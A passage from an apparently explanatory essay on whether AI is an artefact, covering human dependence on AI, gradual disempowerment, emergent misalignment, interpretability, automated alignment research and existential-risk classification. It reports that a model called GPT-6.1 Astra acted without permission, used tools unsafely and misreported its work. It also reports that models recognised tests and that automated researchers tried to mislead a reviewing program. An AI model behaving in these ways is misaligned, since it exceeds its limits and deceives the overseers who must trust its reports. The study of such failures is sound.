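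Developers can weaken these loops. The music service could show some songs at random and compare how people respond to song A when it is at the top and when it is not. But a company that earns money from each play may be content with the higher play count and have little interest in testing it.

### Dependence, lost skill and lost influence

The risks that come first on this view can develop while every AI system works as intended. One is that people come to depend on AI so heavily that they cannot easily stop using it. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, a response to Rainey and Hochberg, distinguishes five levels of integration:

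| Level | What it involves | Shi's view of present AI |
|---|---|---|
| Using a tool | People could stop using the system without reorganising how they think | Current tools |
| Support for thinking | The system finds or arranges information, while people set the goals and judge the results | Common |
| Lasting routines | Each side's next step regularly depends on the other's | Emerging |
| Shared history | Joint records influence what both do later | Possible with some agents |
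| Joint thinking | The person and the system together maintain and revise memories that guide many activities | Not established |

Shi points out that depending on a technology is different from being integrated with it. A driver may be unable to get across town without a navigation system, even though the system remains an ordinary external aid. A human–AI combination could also, in principle, pass Rainey's evolutionary tests without having anything like a single mind. Shi is also concerned about the middle levels, where an error in a shared record could affect later decisions and even how people describe themselves.

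People who depend on a tool can lose skills. Leroi-Gourhan thought humans had always moved skills into tools, and few people regret that they cannot make a flint blade. The loss is more dangerous when people need the skill to check the tool. A radiologist who rarely reads a scan without AI may gradually get worse at noticing when the AI is wrong. The hospital would still have a person supervising the system, but the supervision would be less reliable. Staff could keep the skill by reading some scans unaided, though this would use up some of the time that the AI saves.

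People could also lose influence over society as a whole. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they need people to take part. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so it has reason to keep them reasonably content. A company needs workers, who can leave or strike. If AI does more of this work, people lose bargaining power even if nobody takes away their formal rights. Losses in one area can also worsen losses in others, for example when companies that no longer need many workers use their profits to influence the law.

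Haff made a similar point about the technosphere's dependence on people's work. Hendrycks also expects gradual displacement, but attributes it largely to selection for selfish AI systems. Kulveit and colleagues' argument holds even if every system does what its owner asks. That makes the problem harder to solve with better-behaved AI, and it means there may be no single failure to alert people to what is happening.

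The argument is weaker where people have influence that does not come from their work. Retired people in democracies, for example, have considerable political power because they vote. But their societies still depend on the work of other voters. It is uncertain whether voting alone would protect people if almost nobody's work were needed, because no large society has been in that position.

If children inherited AI from their parents, as in Rainey's thought experiment, whoever set the rules could influence what each generation learned. Rainey worries that states or religious groups might alter the inherited algorithms to serve their own goals. Narayanan and Kapoor have a similar concern about concentrated power.

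### Whether AI differs from a hammer

Rainey argues that people and AI may become dependent on each other much faster than people and hammers do, because AI can learn from people, respond immediately and provoke them to act, while a hammer hardly responds to its user. He is answering a fair objection, which he raises himself, that coevolution may tell us nothing about AI in particular because all technology changes the people who use it. People also shape hammers, hammers affect how people live, and hammer designs pass from one generation to the next.

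This difference is real, but it does not set AI apart from everything else people have lived with. A sheepdog also learns from its shepherd and responds at once, and shepherds and dogs have changed each other over many generations. AI differs from a sheepdog in having the scale of a mass-produced object. It can work with millions of people at the same time, and the company that supplies it can change its behaviour overnight.

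The speed of change may matter more than the novelty of AI. In Leroi-Gourhan's account, brains and tools had hundreds of thousands of years to adjust to each other. Human genes cannot adapt to a product that its developer replaces every few months, so people have to adjust through habits, schools and laws. *Becoming human in the age of AI* is fairly optimistic about human adaptability, arguing that the capacities that let *Homo sapiens* settle on every continent will also shape its coevolution with AI. But unlike the landscapes those settlers adapted to, AI learns from the people who are adapting to it.

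AI may not be the first technology to become part of a larger human individual. According to *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, some researchers have proposed that closed human groups and their cultures together formed a kind of organism more than half a million years ago, though the paper describes this line of enquiry as "more speculative" than others in the field. If the proposal were right, AI would be joining a collective that people have been part of for most of their history.

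AI can still be an artefact if people and technology coevolve. But coevolution gives a reason to doubt the artefact view's usual assumption that people's purposes are fixed before they make anything. This complicates alignment, because AI systems may influence the intentions they should follow. By the end of March, the invented music service could please more listeners by playing song A than it could in January, partly because it had changed what they liked.

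## How far developers design a trained model

Even a developer whose purpose never changed might be unable to make a model that served it. Many people who call AI an artefact assume that its makers largely determine what it is like. Others reply that developers grow AI systems and find out afterwards what they are like. Researchers can test parts of this disagreement, because it concerns what developers can predict, explain and repair.

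### "Grown, not made"

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the best-known version of the second argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accept that engineers write ordinary, readable code, but that code only adjusts the model's parameters, and the model is the enormous set of numbers that results. In *Why does gradient descent matter?*, a page on the book's website, they argue that an expert can therefore know a lot about gradient descent, the usual training procedure, and very little about the model it grows. When developers demand a new ability, they get whatever mostly working answer the procedure happens to find.

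*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, from the same website, gives the example of squirrels. Squirrels that hid nuts survived more winters, so natural selection produced an urge to hide nuts. It did not produce squirrels that understand winter and plan for it, because that would have required a far more sophisticated brain. Similarly, a taste for sugar led our ancestors to nourishing food and now leads people to sweets.

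Yudkowsky and Soares think training strengthens whatever improves a model's score soonest. Different aims can lead to the same score. If the score depends on users' ratings, a model that aims to win approval may score as well as one that aims to help. They think recent models have ended up with something like an urge to flatter, which becomes dangerous when a user is at risk of psychosis.

They conclude that developers play the role of natural selection rather than that of an engineer. In their view, a far more capable AI would have many such drives and far more ways to satisfy them, so it would pursue things nobody intended, with human extinction as a side effect.

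Training can produce a drive that nobody chose, and flattery is a believable example. The argument's conclusion is less well supported, because developers, unlike natural selection, can examine what they have produced and try again. The conclusion therefore also requires developers to miss the wrong drives, or be unable to remove them, while a system is still weak enough to correct, and the comparison with squirrels cannot show that this will happen.

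### What the metaphor gets right and leaves vague

Sean Trott, who researches language models, has used the "grown, not made" metaphor himself but has mixed feelings about it. In *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?*, he compares a language model with a toaster oven. He doesn't know exactly how a toaster oven works, but he assumes that somebody does. With a language model, he identifies two things that nobody fully understands.

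One question is why models acquire abilities that nobody explicitly trained them to have. Trott imagines a machine of cogs and levers that engineers train to give off certain patterns of exhaust fumes. They discover that it has also learned to drive, moving forwards and backwards as the situation requires. A language model trained to predict words likewise becomes sensitive to grammar, to whether an event is plausible and to what a character in a story knows.

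The other is how the parameters produce the behaviour. Anyone can read the parameters of an open model and repeat every step of its arithmetic, but researchers have to run experiments to find out what a given group of parameters is for. For example, they have found circuits that detect when a word has appeared earlier in a text and predict that the word that followed it then will follow it again. Trott thinks such work is making progress, though some in the field consider it unnecessary. A reviewer of one of his papers objected that researchers already know, more or less, how these models work.

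Trott thinks the metaphor is useful because "grow" allows for a human grower. A gardener chooses the soil, how deep to plant the seeds and how much to water them, but doesn't control the growth directly. Martin Wattenberg, who studies language models at Harvard, makes the same comparison in Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025), noting that people can water and weed a tomato plant without knowing how it works. But Trott thinks the metaphor doesn't convey what people fail to understand, or why. He would rather say plainly that engineers know what they train models to do and how, but not always why the models also do other things.

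Comparing training to gardening can mislead in both directions. Developers choose what to reward, whereas no gardener wrote the instructions in a tomato seed, so developers contribute more in that respect. But a gardener knows from countless earlier plants what a tomato seed will produce, while developers training a model larger than any before have less evidence about the result. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call these models "engineering artifacts" but hold that nobody can reliably predict all of a model's abilities before training it. They add that researchers can often trace an ability to the training data afterwards. For example, a model's ability to suggest plausible chess moves is easier to explain if it has read thousands of games.

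### Four parts of design

"Designed" can mean several things, which people can measure separately:

- Purpose chosen: the makers decide in advance what the thing is for. Outsiders can compare the stated purpose with what people use it for.
- Properties specified: the makers settle in advance the traits that matter to users. A team could write down its expectations before training and count the surprises afterwards.
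- Workings understood: someone can predict how changing a part will change the behaviour.
- Faults correctable: once people know about a fault, they can remove it. The measures are how much of the fault goes, how long the repair takes and what else gets worse.

| | Toaster | Bred dog | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose chosen | Browning bread | Herding, hunting or company, though the dog has ends of its own | Broad aims from the developer, particular tasks from users |
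| Properties specified | Nearly all | Some, through the choice of parents | Some, through data, rewards and tests |
| Workings understood | Almost completely | The anatomy well, the basis of behaviour much less | The arithmetic completely, what most of it achieves poorly |
| Faults correctable | Usually, by changing a part | Partly by training the dog, or over generations by breeding | Often quickly if a test exists, with possible side effects |

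A toaster scores well on all four, so its makers rarely need to distinguish them. The scores in the other two columns are more uneven. A breeder may need several generations to remove an inherited defect, while a developer can retrain a small model in half an hour. But breeders know roughly what a litter of sheepdogs will be like, from centuries of experience with dogs. There is no sensible way to add the four into one score for "how designed" a thing is, because people can understand a fault without being able to correct it, and vice versa.

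### Training with unwanted results

Developers often fine-tune a model, which means training it further on examples of a particular task. This can change the model's behaviour far beyond that task. In emergent misalignment, narrow fine-tuning makes a model behave badly across a broad range of questions. Engineers don't face a comparable problem when they change a toaster's heating element.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the damage from fine-tuning a model on a narrow task is broad but affects answers to some questions more than others. They varied the training schedule, looking for a version that learned the narrow task equally well and behaved better elsewhere, but found no strong example. They also found that fine-tuning had shifted the model's internal activity in similar directions for the training questions and the broader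 test questions, which may help explain why the effect spreads.

This is evidence that developers do not fully specify a model's properties even when they choose every training example. But Zhang and colleagues also found that they could use a model's internal activity before fine-tuning to predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. If such predictions become reliable, developers could treat emergent misalignment as a known side effect and test for it in advance.

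OpenAI met a similar problem in a commercial model. In September 2026 it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had designed to handle complex tasks with less human help and had planned to release in October. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that, in internal tests, the model sometimes continued with a project without asking for permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and misreported what it had done. Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that it was also more deceptive than its predecessor.

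Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the new model was less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up on difficult tasks, but that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. The company had chosen the model's purpose and got one of the properties it wanted, but other properties got worse.

The case is also evidence of some control, since OpenAI found the faults before release and did not sell the model. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures* reports that the company planned to keep the underlying model and train it further. Nearly two months later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Bloomberg's article gives no results for the tests that the earlier model had failed, so it does not establish that OpenAI corrected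 the faults. It also reports that OpenAI had resumed training its most capable systems only after cutting off their internet access. That precaution makes the models' surroundings safer, but it does not give the company more control over what training produces.

### Reading what a model does not write

In *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, Yudkowsky and Soares set a high standard for understanding, using Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, as their example. Deep Blue's engineers could have explained the exact meaning of every number in it. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained models, is nowhere near that level of understanding.

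A small model answered that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Researchers at the laboratory Transluce found that its internal activity was associated with dates and Bible verses, where 9.11 does come after 9.9. When they suppressed this activity, the model gave the right answer. Yudkowsky applauded the demonstration but noted that anyone could easily have fixed the same fault in a five-line program.

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic published a more general method. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for concepts that a model is ready to put into words but may never write. As a model processes text, it passes a long list of numbers, *h*, through a series of layers that each update it. Gurnee and colleagues calculated how a tiny change in *h* at one layer would alter the list at the last layer, for the current word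 and for later ones. They averaged the result over 1,000 prompts to get a table of effects, *J*. They then calculated

scores = softmax(*W* · norm(*J* *h*)),

where "norm" rescales the numbers, *W* is the model's own final step for turning them into a score for each token, and "softmax" turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one. The tokens with the highest scores are those that *h* generally disposes the model to produce, now or later. Averaging over many prompts matters because it separates this general tendency from what the model happens to write in one conversation.

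Gurnee and colleagues asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. Their method detected the words "halfway" and "done" inside the model, though neither was in the request or the answer. In a model that other training had made prone to writing malicious code, it detected "secretly" and "trick". Sometimes the internal words suggested that a model had recognised a test as "fake" or "fictional". When the researchers removed these representations, the model could show harmful tendencies that had stayed hidden.

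The researchers also used the method to change a model's behaviour. They trained it to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its conduct improved even when nobody interrupted it, and removing the related internal concepts largely reversed the improvement. This is good evidence that the researchers partly understood the model, because they predicted what the training would do and then largely undid its effect.

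The researchers acknowledge that the method is approximate and incomplete. It mainly finds concepts that fit in a single token, produces mostly noise in about the first third of the layers, and cannot read most of the model's processing. Anthropic also has an interest in showing that it can inspect its products. However, others can check the basic technique, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

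### Repairing known faults

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports on work connected with Anthropic in which AI agents tried to correct ten faults in other models, including deception, flattery and revealing private information. Most of the models were small. One was the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, which the agents tried to make less biased and more likely to signal uncertainty.

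For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read earlier research, proposed training methods and tested them for up to 48 hours. Each attempt trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. The agents were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model, and the evaluators rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's scores for knowledge, mathematics or instruction-following.

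Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap to a perfect score each method closed:

fraction closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

If a model answered 60 per cent of the questions honestly before training and 80 per cent afterwards, the fraction of the gap closed would be 0.2/0.4, or one half. Each fault had three to five tests, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions. With fractions of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the ordinary average is 0.33 but the geometric mean is 0, so an agent could not succeed by improving on some tests and neglecting another.

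For each of the ten faults, the best method also improved on the original model's score in a test that the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large and mostly held up in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. Training against only one test did not produce a general fix.

The agents also did better than the best ideas from 28 experienced human researchers on the seven faults for which the researchers had submitted ideas. But the researchers had at most eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat this as a direct comparison.

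The agents reduced all ten faults but did not eliminate them. For flattery, the complete system closed only 23 and 29 per cent of the gap in two of the comparisons. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on all ten faults together in an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Using about 2,400 training examples, it brought the model to an alignment score of 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. The early version had already had some alignment training, so the agent did not produce the whole improvement.

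These results are evidence that people can correct a fault without fully understanding it if they can measure it. They are less reassuring about faults that nobody has a test for. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the repairs would survive long training on other tasks, which is how developers produce agents such as Astra. They also caught the automated researchers cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the program that reviewed its plans.

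Finding faults may also become harder as models improve. Evan Hubinger, who leads tests of Anthropic's alignment methods, wrote in September that auditing models for alignment is "starting to get really hard" (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). He thinks researchers will need new techniques, such as ones based on interpretability.

### Whether makers must understand what they make

People have often made and used things before understanding how they work. Chemists at Bayer made aspirin in 1897, but nobody worked out how it relieves pain until the 1970s. Surgeons have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s, and scientists still do not fully understand how they work. Farmers bred maize for thousands of years before anyone knew about genes. These examples cast doubt on the claim by Anthropic's co-founder Dario Amodei, quoted in AFP's *Inner workings of AI an enigma* (2025), that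 the lack of understanding of AI is "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". Aspirin was an artefact before anyone could explain how it relieves pain, which suggests that a poorly understood AI model can be one too.

A commenter in the online discussion *Most People Don't Realize We Have No Idea How Our AIs Work* divides engineered artefacts into those whose behaviour people can readily explain, such as bridges and aeroplanes, and those whose behaviour they cannot, such as most drugs, cultivated plants and trained models.

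Philosophers' definitions lead to the same conclusion. Juvshik discusses Amie Thomasson's proposed condition that makers need a substantially correct idea of the kind of thing they are making. Someone who pushes dirt into a pile and calls it a chair has not made one, partly because they do not know what chairs are for. Under this condition, a carpenter must know what makes something a chair but does not need to know the chemistry of wood. Juvshik allows that someone can make a wine rack by bringing home a suitable piece of driftwood and using it as one, although nobody designed its shape.

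By this standard, GPT-6.1 Astra and Olmo 3 are both artefacts as language models. But if OpenAI was also trying to make an assistant that stays within its instructions and reports honestly on its work, it had not yet succeeded. Poor control therefore affects which kind of artefact the developers have made, but it does not make the model natural. This fits Fourie's claim that artefacts can have tendencies nobody planned.

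The comparison with medicines is limited, because a poorly understood agent is more likely to surprise people than a poorly understood drug. Aspirin does not choose a series of actions, so doctors can learn most of what matters by giving it to many patients and observing the results. An agent may face situations that none of its tests included, and it may recognise when it is being tested.

### Results that would change minds

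People trust dogs and medicines that they cannot fully explain, so explaining every number in a model is not the most useful test, although Yudkowsky and Soares could point to Deep Blue and ask for it. It would be more useful for one team to study only a model's internal activity and predict faults that no one had planted or observed. A second team would then look for those faults in situations that were new to the model. If the predictions were right, and repairs based on them lasted through further training and also worked on more capable models, the claim that developers cannot know or change what they have grown would be much weaker. Reading a model accurately would not be enough because, as Yudkowsky and Soares point out, people might still be unable to change what they found.

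People who think developers are gaining control should change their minds if repaired faults keep returning after more training, or if each new model has serious faults that existing tests miss. They should also worry if models have only learned to behave well in tests. To check this, researchers could combine the two Anthropic studies by taking a model that the automated researchers had repaired, removing its internal signs of recognising a test, and seeing whether the old behaviour came back.

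## Where research on existential risk places AI

Researchers who study existential risk compare AI with other threats to humanity, such as asteroids and nuclear war. They often divide these threats into natural ones and ones that people cause, but they disagree about where AI belongs.

### From outcomes to origins

Many researchers date the field from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002). Bostrom sorted the dangers by how they would end, not by where they would come from:

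- Bangs: intelligent life from Earth goes extinct in a fairly sudden disaster.
- Crunches: people survive but never develop into "posthumans" with much greater abilities.
- Shrieks: a posthuman civilisation arises but achieves only a narrow part of what is possible and desirable.
- Whimpers: a posthuman civilisation arises and then slowly loses almost everything people value.

A badly programmed superintelligence can fall into two of these classes. If it kills everyone, the result is a bang, which Bostrom roughly ranked as the fourth most probable of eleven. If it takes over and pursues its faulty goals in a world that still contains intelligent life, the result is a shriek. A superintelligence that worked perfectly could also lead to a shriek if the small group controlling it had bad aims.

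Bostrom mentioned the origin of risks only in passing in the paper. He thought that before the mid-twentieth century, a large asteroid or comet was probably the only significant existential risk. He ranked natural disease ninth and asteroids tenth among the bangs, and left out supervolcanoes and exploding stars as too unlikely. He considered the first atomic bomb test the first man-made existential risk, because some people feared it would ignite the atmosphere. This turned out to be physically impossible, but he counted it as a risk because the people involved could not be certain.

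The philosopher Toby Ord made origin much more prominent in *The Precipice* (2020), with separate chapters on natural, anthropogenic and future risks. He puts AI among the future risks, along with engineered pandemics. But he still includes AI in his total for human-caused risks, so "future" describes when the danger arrives and is not a third kind of origin.

Ord also estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years. He put it at about 1 in 10,000 for all natural risks together and about 1 in 10 for AI that does not share human values, figures that McAleese (2022) uses in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* His total from all sources was 1 in 6, so AI accounted for more than half. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* points out Ord's warning that the numbers were not completely objective and were meant only to give the right order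 of magnitude. The figure for AI assumes that people will make serious efforts to reduce the risk.

The estimates are judgements made in 2020, before chatbots came into wide use. Ord reviewed four of the risks in a 2024 lecture, *The Precipice revisited*. He thought the risk from climate change was falling, because countries had made progress on emissions and extreme warming looked less likely, but that the risk of nuclear war had risen after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The COVID-19 pandemic had exposed weak institutions but had also led to better vaccine development. He noted that the public had become much more aware of the dangers of AI. This awareness may lead to better precautions, but it is not evidence of how large the risk is.

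### What a record of survival can establish

Ord's figure for natural risks has much better support than his figure for AI. In AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020), he explained that humanity has survived about 2,000 centuries. If natural disasters had a 1 per cent chance of wiping it out each century, its chance of surviving this long would be 0.99 to the power of 2,000, or about 2 in a billion.

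Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, developed this into a formal calculation. They assumed that our ancestors faced a constant risk of extinction, *r*, each year. The chance of surviving for *t* years is then

*e*^(−*rt*),

where *e* is about 2.718. If *r* is 1 in 14,000 and *t* is 200,000 years, *rt* is about 14.3, and *e*^(−14.3) is about 6 in 10 million. Since humans did survive, the natural risk is almost certainly lower than that. Smaller risks are harder to rule out:

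| Record of survival | Risk in each year | Risk in each century | Chance of surviving that long |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | 1 in 14,000 | About 1 in 140 | 6 in 10 million |
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | 1 in 87,000 | About 1 in 870 | 1 in 10 |
| The genus *Homo*, 2 million years | 1 in 870,000 | About 1 in 8,700 | 1 in 10 |

The last column gives the chance that a group facing the supposed risk would last as long as ours has, not the probability that the risk is that high. Ord's estimate of 1 in 10,000 a century is a little below the lowest risk in the table.

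One objection, which Bostrom raised in 2002, is that only survivors can do this calculation, so they will always find that they survived. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this objection by supposing that a species must become capable of science before it can study its own past. If extinction were very likely, the few species that got that far would mostly have done so unusually quickly and would look back on a short history, but ours is long. In their simplest model, correcting for this bias changed the limits by less than a factor of two.

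The bias would be serious if science almost always took about 200,000 years to develop. The researchers consider this implausible, partly because some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools about 164,000 years ago, long before these became common in Europe.

The calculation covers only dangers that have stayed the same or declined over human history, so it excludes nuclear weapons. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis between one in three and even. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out that if one nuclear war in a thousand caused extinction, the risk that year was more than four times their 1 in 14,000 limit.

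AI has no comparable record either. By October 2026 the public had been using ChatGPT for about four years. Even if AI had a 40 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the chance of getting through four years without one would be about 13 per cent (0.6⁴), so this period rules out very little. The assumption of a constant risk also fails, because the systems of 2026 are far more capable than those of 2022. The method therefore gives no upper limit for AI. That does not mean the risk is high, but Ord's estimate of 1 in 10 rests on arguments about what AI might do, and nobody can check it against a record of survival.

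This calculation covers only dangers that earlier humans lived with, whether or not anyone intended them. If natural selection acts on AI systems, as Hendrycks argues, AI is natural in one sense, but our ancestors' survival is still no evidence that people will survive AI. A natural disease can also fall outside the calculation if air travel spreads it much further than before.

The extinction of other human species makes the division between natural and anthropogenic risk look less clear. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note that our lineage probably drove some of these species to extinction, and call this an early form of anthropogenic risk. For those species, however, the danger was a competitor that had evolved naturally.

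McAleese uses the gap between natural and AI risk to consider whether people should delay superintelligent AI. He guesses that each extra year of safety research would reduce the risk from AI by one percentage point. A year's delay would expose people to another year of natural hazards, which adds only 0.0001 percentage points of risk on Ord's figures. Delay would clearly be worthwhile if natural hazards were the only other danger, but people would also spend longer facing risks from technologies such as synthetic biology, which a well-aligned superintelligence might help them control. Whether to delay therefore depends much more on the other human-caused risks than on the natural ones.

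He also distinguishes "state risks", which build up for as long as a situation lasts, from "step risks", which come with a particular event. Asteroids and nuclear arsenals are both state risks, despite their different origins. The first superintelligence would be a step risk, so an annual rate of risk would describe it badly.

### Human-caused, emerging or an agent

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues discuss artificial general intelligence alongside biotechnology as a possible danger of future technology. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) instead lists three sources of catastrophe: natural causes such as a supervolcano, anthropogenic sources such as nuclear conflict, and "emerging threats, such as misaligned artificial superintelligence".

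This is only weak support for treating AI as a separate category. Kasirzadeh doesn't argue that superintelligence would have a third kind of origin, and "emerging" describes how recent a threat is. Nuclear weapons were an emerging threat in 1945. A separate heading may still be useful if it reminds people that they have decades of experience managing nuclear weapons and none managing a superintelligence.

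Torres (2016), in *Agential Risks*, divides human-caused risks into accidental by-products of industry, such as climate change, and the misuse of technologies that people can use for good or harm. Torres thinks researchers studying misuse have focused on the tools and neglected those who might use them.

Torres imagines two worlds. One has peaceful inhabitants and many technologies that could wipe them out, and the other has warlike inhabitants and only one such technology. The warlike world is more likely to destroy itself, so counting dangerous technologies is not enough to tell which world is at greater risk. Torres therefore sorts risks by the agents who might cause a catastrophe, whether deliberately or by mistake.

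Torres treats narrow AI as a tool, but holds that a system with human-level intelligence or more is an agent in its own right, which could use other tools such as nuclear weapons or a biology laboratory. A human who set out to end the species would have to want everyone else dead and not mind dying too, and few people meet both conditions. A superintelligence could kill people without any such wish, because they stood between it and its goal, so looking for a wish to kill would not be enough to identify a dangerous system.

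An agent in this sense only has to be able to choose its own actions, a much lower standard than Jaeger's or Barandiaran and Almendros's, which require an agent to maintain itself as living things do. Human-level intelligence may also be the wrong threshold, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face could do damage whether or not they matched people in general intelligence.

### Sorting by vulnerability

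Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, argue that the field concentrates too much on spectacular causes of disaster. They adapt a formula from disaster research:

existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure.

The hazard is the outside danger, vulnerability is a weakness in the society it strikes, and exposure is the contact between the danger and the society. An earthquake does little harm if buildings can withstand it or if nobody lives nearby. Nobody can measure a civilisation's vulnerability precisely enough to calculate risks with the formula, but it implies that people can reduce a risk without removing the hazard.

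Liu and colleagues distinguish four kinds of vulnerability:

| Kind | Why it exists | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ontological | It comes with being human | People's constant need for food, water and air |
| Passive | Nobody has put a defence in place | No working asteroid defence, weak global institutions |
| Active | Something people built or do has a weakness | Security flaws in widely used computer chips, centralised power grids |
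| Intentional | Someone keeps it for a purpose | Software flaws that intelligence services leave open |

This approach draws attention to risks from AI far short of superintelligence. Better surveillance might help a government catch someone engineering a pandemic, but it could also help a dictatorship find its opponents. AI that located a rival's hidden nuclear weapons could make war more likely, since a country that fears losing its weapons has a reason to use them first. Unemployment, automated cyberattacks and propaganda could also create so much distrust that governments fail to cooperate on climate change or engineered diseases.

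It also changes which remedies people consider, and gives more weight to the kind of stronger defences that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. Liu and colleagues warn that governments might fund technical research on AI safety, feel they have dealt with the problem, and neglect slower institutional reforms.

AI appears in more than one place in this scheme. Liu and colleagues list misaligned AI as an intentional vulnerability, which is odd, because developers do not normally intend misalignment. They also list AI as an indirect exposure, a danger that arises from arrangements people made for another purpose. This category fits better because companies build AI to sell products and carry out research.

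*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) uses Ord's term "existential risk factor" for something that makes a catastrophe more likely, or harder to deal with, without necessarily being one itself. A war between great powers is the usual example, because it could lead to the use of nuclear weapons or the development of worse ones. The paper suggests that existing AI could be a risk factor too, since it changes the balance of power among countries, companies and citizens. For instance, fear of losing a race to develop AI might lead governments to neglect safety and cooperate less. The paper describes plausible routes to disaster but does not estimate how much any of them adds to the risk.

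Sorting risks by vulnerability is less helpful when a hazard is overwhelming. Liu and colleagues accept that resilience would hardly matter if a physics experiment made this part of space uninhabitable. Yudkowsky and Soares think a misaligned superintelligence would be almost as hard to survive, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor think people can keep AI from gaining that much power. So the value of better defences depends on how powerful the AI is.

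### Whether the field favours speculative harms

Other critics think research on existential risk draws attention away from current harms. In *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of *Calamity Theory* (2021), Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods argue that Bostrom's definition is needlessly strict. A danger must be both global and terminal to qualify, so planetary-scale violence counts as a lesser risk if humanity could recover. Bostrom wrote that even a Nazi-style regime lasting a decade would be "endurable" in this sense. He added that this did not make such events acceptable or unimportant, but researchers who use his definition to choose their subjects may still overlook them.

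Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, says existential risk researchers prefer speculating about AI to studying disasters for which there is plenty of evidence, and links this to the interests of the technology industry. Such links are a good reason to check the researchers' claims carefully, but they do not make the claims false.

In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk and AI. They searched two large academic databases in September 2024, found 233 entries, and removed duplicates and papers that did not fit their criteria. At least two of the three researchers read each remaining paper. They found many bold claims with little support. Some papers defined dangerous AI by its consciousness or self-awareness, and one said that AI would develop motives as it became aware of its own mortality. Few papers considered the companies,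 infrastructure and politics on which any future AI would depend.

Bareis and colleagues also give examples of the field's influence on politics. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about the "risk of extinction from AI" to the European Parliament. A Californian bill would have made companies responsible for preventing catastrophic harm from models more advanced than any then known to exist, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. They also name the investor Marc Andreessen among those whose political ties helped bring the existential-risk agenda to Washington, although they describe him as an accelerationist, someone who wants technology to develop faster.

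The review is good evidence that much of the academic literature is weak. It is less informative about the whole debate, because much of the argument is in books, blogs and other work that the review excluded. Examples of political influence also do not establish that present harms lost attention as a result, since both kinds of harm could have gained attention as public interest in AI grew. Researchers would need to compare the funding, staff or legislative time given to each and find out whether gains for one left less for the other.

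Researchers on existential risk have two main replies. The first is that some speculation is unavoidable. Bostrom argued that people usually learn to manage dangers by trial and error, but cannot do so with a disaster that leaves nobody to learn from it. This justifies studying dangers before there is direct evidence of them, though it does not excuse poor arguments about machine consciousness. The second is that some of the subject is less speculative than when Bareis and colleagues did their search. The breach at Hugging Face was far from an existential catastrophe, but was a real case of AI agents acting outside their developer's control.

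The other reply is that present harms could themselves lead to an existential catastrophe. In 2023 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said his worries about existential risk differed from the concerns of Timnit Gebru, a prominent researcher on AI's social harms. Kasirzadeh thinks this separation hides an important connection. On the usual "decisive" account, a very powerful AI system causes a sudden catastrophe. On the "accumulative" account, smaller harms such as disinformation, surveillance and cyberattacks weaken institutions over time, until a modest shock causes a collapse from which people cannot recover. The gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe is another slow route to catastrophe, though it need not end in a sudden collapse.

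The accumulative account gives the two groups a reason to work together, but it is still a hypothesis, and nobody knows how much damage societies could absorb before they collapsed. It also addresses only part of the criticism, because many critics want governments to deal with biased policing or mass surveillance for the harm these do to people now, and would want this even if civilisation were certain to survive.

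## What the label changes in public judgement and in law

Courts and governments have to deal with harm from AI whatever researchers conclude about extinction, and to do so they have to give AI a label. The label might change how people judge an event, which psychologists can test. In law, it can determine who pays for an injury and what the victim has to prove.

### The same harm from people and from nature

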